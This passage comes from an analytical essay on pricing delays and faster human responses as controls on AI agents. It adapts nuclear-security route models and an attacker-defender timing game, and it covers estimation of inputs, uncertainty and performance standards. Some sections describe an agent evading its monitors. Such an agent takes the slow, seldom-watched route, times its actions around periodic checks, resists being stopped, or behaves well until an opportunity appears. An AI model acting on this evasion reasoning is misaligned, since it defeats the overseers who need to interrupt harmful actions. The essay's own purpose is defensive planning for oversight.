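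The exponential distribution is convenient, but the estimate depends heavily on it. If response times were more predictable, following a normal distribution with a mean of one hour and a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the extra hour would be worth almost the full $4 million, because nearly every response would come too late with 30 minutes available but in time with 90.

In that case the value is also spread very unevenly across the hour. The first 15 minutes would be worth about $260,000 and the next 15 about $1.7 million. A company that tried a short extension first might wrongly conclude that delay isn't worth paying for.

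Physical security has the same difficulty. Durán, Wyss and colleagues, in *Risk-Informed Management of Enterprise Security*, report that the usual measure of effectiveness changes sharply when the attacker is nearly strong enough to defeat the system, and hardly at all otherwise. The measure therefore performs poorly in cost-benefit analysis. Wyss, Clem and colleagues also criticize its strong nonlinearities in *Risk-based cost-benefit analysis for security assessment problems*. For a gate, a partial remedy is to calculate the value of several delays instead of extrapolating from one.

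### Is it better to slow the agent or speed up the response?

Delay and response capacity make each other more valuable up to a point, after which one can substitute for the other. The next table compares two improvements for companies that start with 30 minutes remaining.

| Average response at the start | Add an hour of delay | Respond ten times as fast | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | $0.36 million | $1.38 million | $2.91 million |
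| 60 minutes | $1.53 million | $2.40 million | $2.43 million |

For the slow company, adding the delay and responding faster are together worth $1.17 million more than the sum of their separate values. Suppose the delay costs $1 million a year and the faster response costs $1.5 million. A manager who assessed each proposal separately would reject both, although together they would save more than they cost.

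For the company with the one-hour response, doing both is hardly better than only speeding up the response, because once the average response takes six minutes, few responses are late enough for the extra hour to help.

If response times are exponentially distributed, an extra minute is worth most when the average response time equals the time remaining. Speeding up responses raises the value of that minute while the average is longer than the time remaining, because more responses would then arrive just too late, and lowers it once the average is shorter.

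As in the four-step example, an hour cut from every response is worth exactly as much as an hour of delay. However, companies can seldom cut a full hour from every response. If the ten-hour company cut its average to nine hours by making every response 10% faster, it would gain only about $21,000 a year, compared with $362,000 from the hour of delay. Most of the time saved would come from responses that would still be hours too late.

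Cutting the average response time by an hour and adding an hour of delay are worth the same when the average is 90 minutes, which is the 30 minutes remaining plus the hour. This assumes that the cut shortens every response by the same proportion. Below 90 minutes, the cut is worth more. A company with a 70-minute average would gain $2.4 million by cutting it to 10 minutes and $1.5 million by adding the hour of delay.

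A faster response also helps on routes that don't pass through the gate. The manual for Sandia National Laboratories' *SAVI* (1989), a program for analysing the security of nuclear sites, notes that relocating guards may be cheaper than adding concrete walls.

A company with slow responders might do better still by holding each risky action until someone has reviewed it, as *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes for new code. If the ten-hour company did this and the agent had no way around the hold, the hold would be worth $3.8 million a year. Holding ten legitimate actions a day for ten hours each, at $20 per hour of delay, would cost $730,000 a year.

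Delaying attackers or speeding up responders doesn't help much if responders already arrive in time but fail to stop the attack. Cipiti, Parks and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Security Model Development of an Electrochemical Facility*, simulated attacks on a nuclear reprocessing plant. The probability of interruption, meaning that responders arrived in time, was 0.99 in every scenario, so more time could have raised it by at most 0.01. The original design prevented theft by up to six outside attackers at least 75% of the time, but it did much worse against sabotage or thieves with inside help.

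The most extensive upgrade raised effectiveness to at least 90% in every scenario. It included earlier detection, better positions for the guards, and obstacles that slowed the attackers. Extra time can therefore help responders succeed once they arrive, as well as help them arrive in time. For example, it can let them disable an agent's leftover processes before the agent acts again. The formula leaves out this benefit unless the company re-estimates $N$ for the longer delay.

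Harm that grows gradually needs a different calculation, because even a late response can prevent some of it. Suppose the $10 million is lost at a steady rate between the alarm and the end of the attack, so that a response that works saves whatever is left. Extending that period from 30 minutes to 90 is then worth about $1.08 million a year if the average response takes one hour, and $187,000 if it takes ten. If the average response takes six minutes, the extension is worth $528,000, about twenty times as much as when all the harm comes at the end, because the slower loss leaves more money to save after six minutes.

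### What if the agent changes its route?

So far, we have assumed that the agent takes the same route with and without the gate. An agent that wants to avoid interruption would take the route where interruption is least likely, which may be slow but seldom watched.

SAVI models a human attacker who avoids detection for as long as an alarm would leave the guards enough time to interrupt him, then takes the fastest way to the target and ignores the alarms. The program works backwards from the target to find the critical detection point, then combines the chances of detection up to that point. It reports the ten routes with the lowest probability of interruption.

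Suppose the company with the one-hour response has two routes to worry about.

| Route | Time remaining at the alarm | Chance of an alarm | Probability of interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, without the gate | 30 minutes | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Direct, with the gate | 90 minutes | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| Slow and seldom watched | 5 hours | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the gate is added, the agent switches from the direct route to the slow one. The probability of interruption rises from 0.20 to 0.25 instead of 0.39, so the gate is worth about $413,000 a year rather than $1.53 million.

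Adding time to the direct route is then worth nothing, because the agent no longer uses it. An extra hour on the slow route is worth only about $8,500, since almost every response to an alarm there already arrives in time. Raising the alarm chance on the slow route from 0.25 to 0.35 would be worth about $795,000. If that chance rose above 0.39, the agent would return to the direct route, and delay there would matter again.

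Durán and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about security investments in general. They compare attacks by difficulty and harm. If a company makes one attack harder but leaves an easier and more harmful one available, the overall risk may not change.

SAVI assumes that the attacker knows every delay, every chance of detection and the guards' response time. That is a sensible worst case for an agent trying to evade its monitors, but it is too pessimistic for accidents, because an agent that deletes a database by mistake doesn't choose the least watched route. If an agent took each of these two routes half the time whatever the company did, the gate would be worth about $767,000. A company that faces both kinds of failure should estimate them separately and add the results.

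### A game between attacker and defender

Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, turned Schwartau's protection, detection and reaction times into a game. An attacker and a defender compete for control of a computer system with no time limit. Each tries to maximize the share of time they control it, minus the cost of their moves.

The attacker attacks every $t_A$ hours and the defender checks the system every $t_D$ hours. Neither knows exactly when the other will move. An attack takes $p$ hours to succeed. The first check after it succeeds takes $d$ hours to detect it, and resetting the system takes another $r$ hours. The times $p$, $d$ and $r$ are constant. A check always detects a completed attack but never one in progress.

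If the defender checks often enough, with $t_D \le t_A - p - d - r$, the defender controls the system for a share

$$1 - \frac{t_D/2 + d + r}{t_A}$$

of the time. The protection time $p$ doesn't appear. It makes the attacker's control start later, but that control still lasts until the next check, the detection and the reset, which take $t_D/2 + d + r$ on average.

If the defender seldom checks, with $t_D \ge t_A + p + d + r$, the share is

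$$\frac{t_A/2 + p}{t_D}$$

Of the three times, only protection time matters in this case. The attacker holds the system most of the time, and after a reset the defender keeps it only until the next attack succeeds. Between these two extremes, all three times matter.

In one example, $p = 3$, $d = 10$ and $r = 1$. If attacks come every 100 hours and checks every 30 hours, the defender controls the system 74% of the time. Five more hours of protection would not change this share, but detecting attacks five hours faster would raise it to 79%. If attacks come every 20 hours and checks every 100 hours, the defender has control only 13% of the time. Five more hours of protection would raise this to 18%, while faster detection would have no effect.

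Farhang and Grossklags also give an example of an equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its timing. The attacker attacks every 14.9 time units and the defender checks every 28.9. This doesn't seem to be an equilibrium, because with their stated costs and formula, the defender's payoff is about −0.16, and checking a tenth as often would raise it to about −0.016. The result about protection time doesn't depend on this example.

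Despite that result, delaying an agent can still be worthwhile if the company's monitor can catch it before it finishes. Suppose a monitor checks every 30 minutes and always recognises an attempt in progress, and the response takes 20 minutes. The company can interrupt a 35-minute route only if a check falls in the first 15 minutes, which has a 50% chance. A 50-minute route always includes a check in the first 30 minutes, which leaves enough time to respond. The extra 15 minutes double the probability of interruption, even though the checks are frequent.

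The game fits a hijacked server better, where the attacker gains from every hour of control. The game also applies when a monitor can recognise only the finished harm. In that case $a$ in the value formula is zero, and delaying an irreversible harm is worth nothing. Another limit is that the game assumes constant times, and Farhang and Grossklags list random times as future work.

### Where can the numbers come from?

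| Input | Possible source | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Logs of refused requests, near misses and incidents | Some attempts go unnoticed |
| Loss per success | Replacement costs, contracts and past incidents | The worst cases are rare |
| Chance of an alarm | Harmless test attempts that the monitoring staff don't know about | Real attempts may be harder to spot |
| Time remaining | Timed tests with and without the gate | A faster model or a new route |
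| Response times | Drills and paging records | Few drills at night |
| Chance that the response works | Drills that check whether every route has closed | Real agents may resist |

A company can use drills to estimate the value of a particular delay without choosing a distribution. For a gate that extends the time remaining from 30 to 90 minutes, it needs only the share of responses that take between 30 and 90 minutes. If 8 of 20 drills fall in that range, the estimated share is 40%, and the extra hour is worth $1.6 million a year in the $10 million example. With only 20 drills, the 95% confidence interval runs from about $0.8 million to $2.6 million.

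The company also has to time its response and the agent's actions in the same way. When Xiao and colleagues tested AIR, their automated response system, they found that a response usually took about as long as the action that had caused the incident. This suggests that an automatic response could stop a harm that needs several more actions, but probably not one that needs only one more.

Public incident logs rarely contain the necessary times. Farhang and Grossklags found that only 5 of the 1,795 hacking and malware incidents in their database of data breaches had an exact figure for how long the attackers took to remove data. Many entries also gave a shorter time for containing a breach than for discovering it, which should be impossible, since both times were supposed to be measured from the break-in. The people who filled in the forms had probably measured containment time from discovery.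 A company's own log should instead record the clock time of the first harmful step, the alarm, the decision and the end of the agent's access.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) counts 60 AI incidents in which people had no timely chance to intervene, 54 of which involved more autonomous agents. These agents work in a sequence of operations, so in principle there could have been time to stop them, but the opportunity passed before anyone could use it. A company whose agents complete irreversible actions without pausing should therefore consider the possibility that it will have no time to intervene. But the count has the same bias as other lists of known incidents, so it can't be used to estimate how often people do have enough time.

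The number of attempts is probably the hardest input to estimate. *Empirical Risk Analysis Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure* warns that data on deliberate attacks are often inadequate or arrive too late, and that using a substitute can lead to an overreaction or a false sense of security. Durán and colleagues say that estimates for rare, extreme attacks can be uncertain by several orders of magnitude. The number of attempts also depends on the defences, which may lead an attacker to give up or choose another target.

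This objection is weaker for agents that go wrong by accident. A company that runs thousands of sessions a day can count how often its agents attempt a forbidden action, much as an engineer counts equipment failures. It would have to count again whenever it changed models, and the count would be of little use for predicting the actions of an agent that behaves well until it sees an opportunity to misbehave.

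### How should uncertainty enter the estimate?

A company should calculate the value for many plausible sets of inputs and average the results. Calculating it once from the average inputs can give a different answer.

Suppose the company in the $10 million example thinks its average response time in a real attack is equally likely to be 6 minutes, 60 minutes or 10 hours. The extra hour is then worth about $641,000 a year, the average of the three values in the first table. If the company instead averaged the three response times, it would get 222 minutes and value the hour at $828,000, almost 30% too high.

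Some inputs also vary together. For example, the most damaging attempts may be the hardest to detect. Suppose half the attempts would cost $1 million and raise an alarm 90% of the time, and the other half would cost $19 million and raise one 10% of the time. The average loss and alarm chance are still $10 million and 0.5, but with a one-hour response the extra hour is worth only about $429,000 instead of $1.53 million. Each simulated attempt should therefore have its own loss and alarm chance.

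When people can't agree on the number of attempts to expect, a company can calculate how many it would take for the gate to pay for itself. If the gate costs $200,000 a year, it breaks even at one attempt every 7.7 years for the company with the one-hour response, one every 22 months for the company with the ten-hour response, and more than seven a year for the company with the six-minute response. People who disagree about the exact rate may still agree on whether it is above or below the break-even rate.

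Sandia National Laboratories similarly recommends changing the value of a doubtful input and running the analysis again. SAVI graphs the worst route's probability of interruption against the response time, which Sandia considers the most critical input.

### When the loss is too large to price

The formula stops being useful when a success could destroy the company or kill many people. Analysts may disagree about $L$ by a factor of a thousand, which changes the gate's value by the same factor. An average is also a poor guide to an unrecoverable loss.

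This problem arose in nuclear security in the 1970s. According to Durán and colleagues, Norman Rasmussen, who led a well-known study of reactor accidents, concluded that its methods couldn't quantify the risk of deliberate attacks because estimates of attack probability didn't meet the statistical requirements. He and later reviewers recommended setting performance standards for the security system instead.

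Termin, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Using Simplified Metrics for Cost-Benefit Analysis (CBA) and Pareto Optimality*, take this approach for infrastructure such as power stations. They assume that an attack will happen, set an acceptable chance that it reaches its target, such as 10%, and look for the cheapest arrangement that meets the limit. In their example, a faster response at the outer barrier cuts the chance of getting past it without interruption from 93% to 34%, at double the cost. That is still above 10% for that barrier alone, but the attacker has to get through four barriers, and the cheapest arrangement already brings the chance over the whole route below 0.1%. The limit should therefore apply to the whole route rather than to each barrier.

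For an AI agent, the company could require a minimum probability of interruption on every known route. Suppose it wants at most 1% of attempts to succeed. With the 0.8 chance of neutralisation from the earlier example, a fifth of attempts would succeed even if every response arrived in time, so the company would have to improve its stop procedure before any delay could meet that target.

If it raised that chance to 0.995, the probability of interruption would also have to be at least 0.995. With a 0.999 chance of an alarm and exponentially distributed response times, the time remaining at the alarm would have to be about 5.5 times the average response time. That is 33 minutes for a company that responds in 6 minutes on average, 5.5 hours for one that takes an hour, and 55 hours for one that takes ten hours.

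A required probability still depends on a judgement about how many attempts to expect. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts and 63% after 100. A company that runs more agents therefore needs a stricter requirement to stay equally safe.
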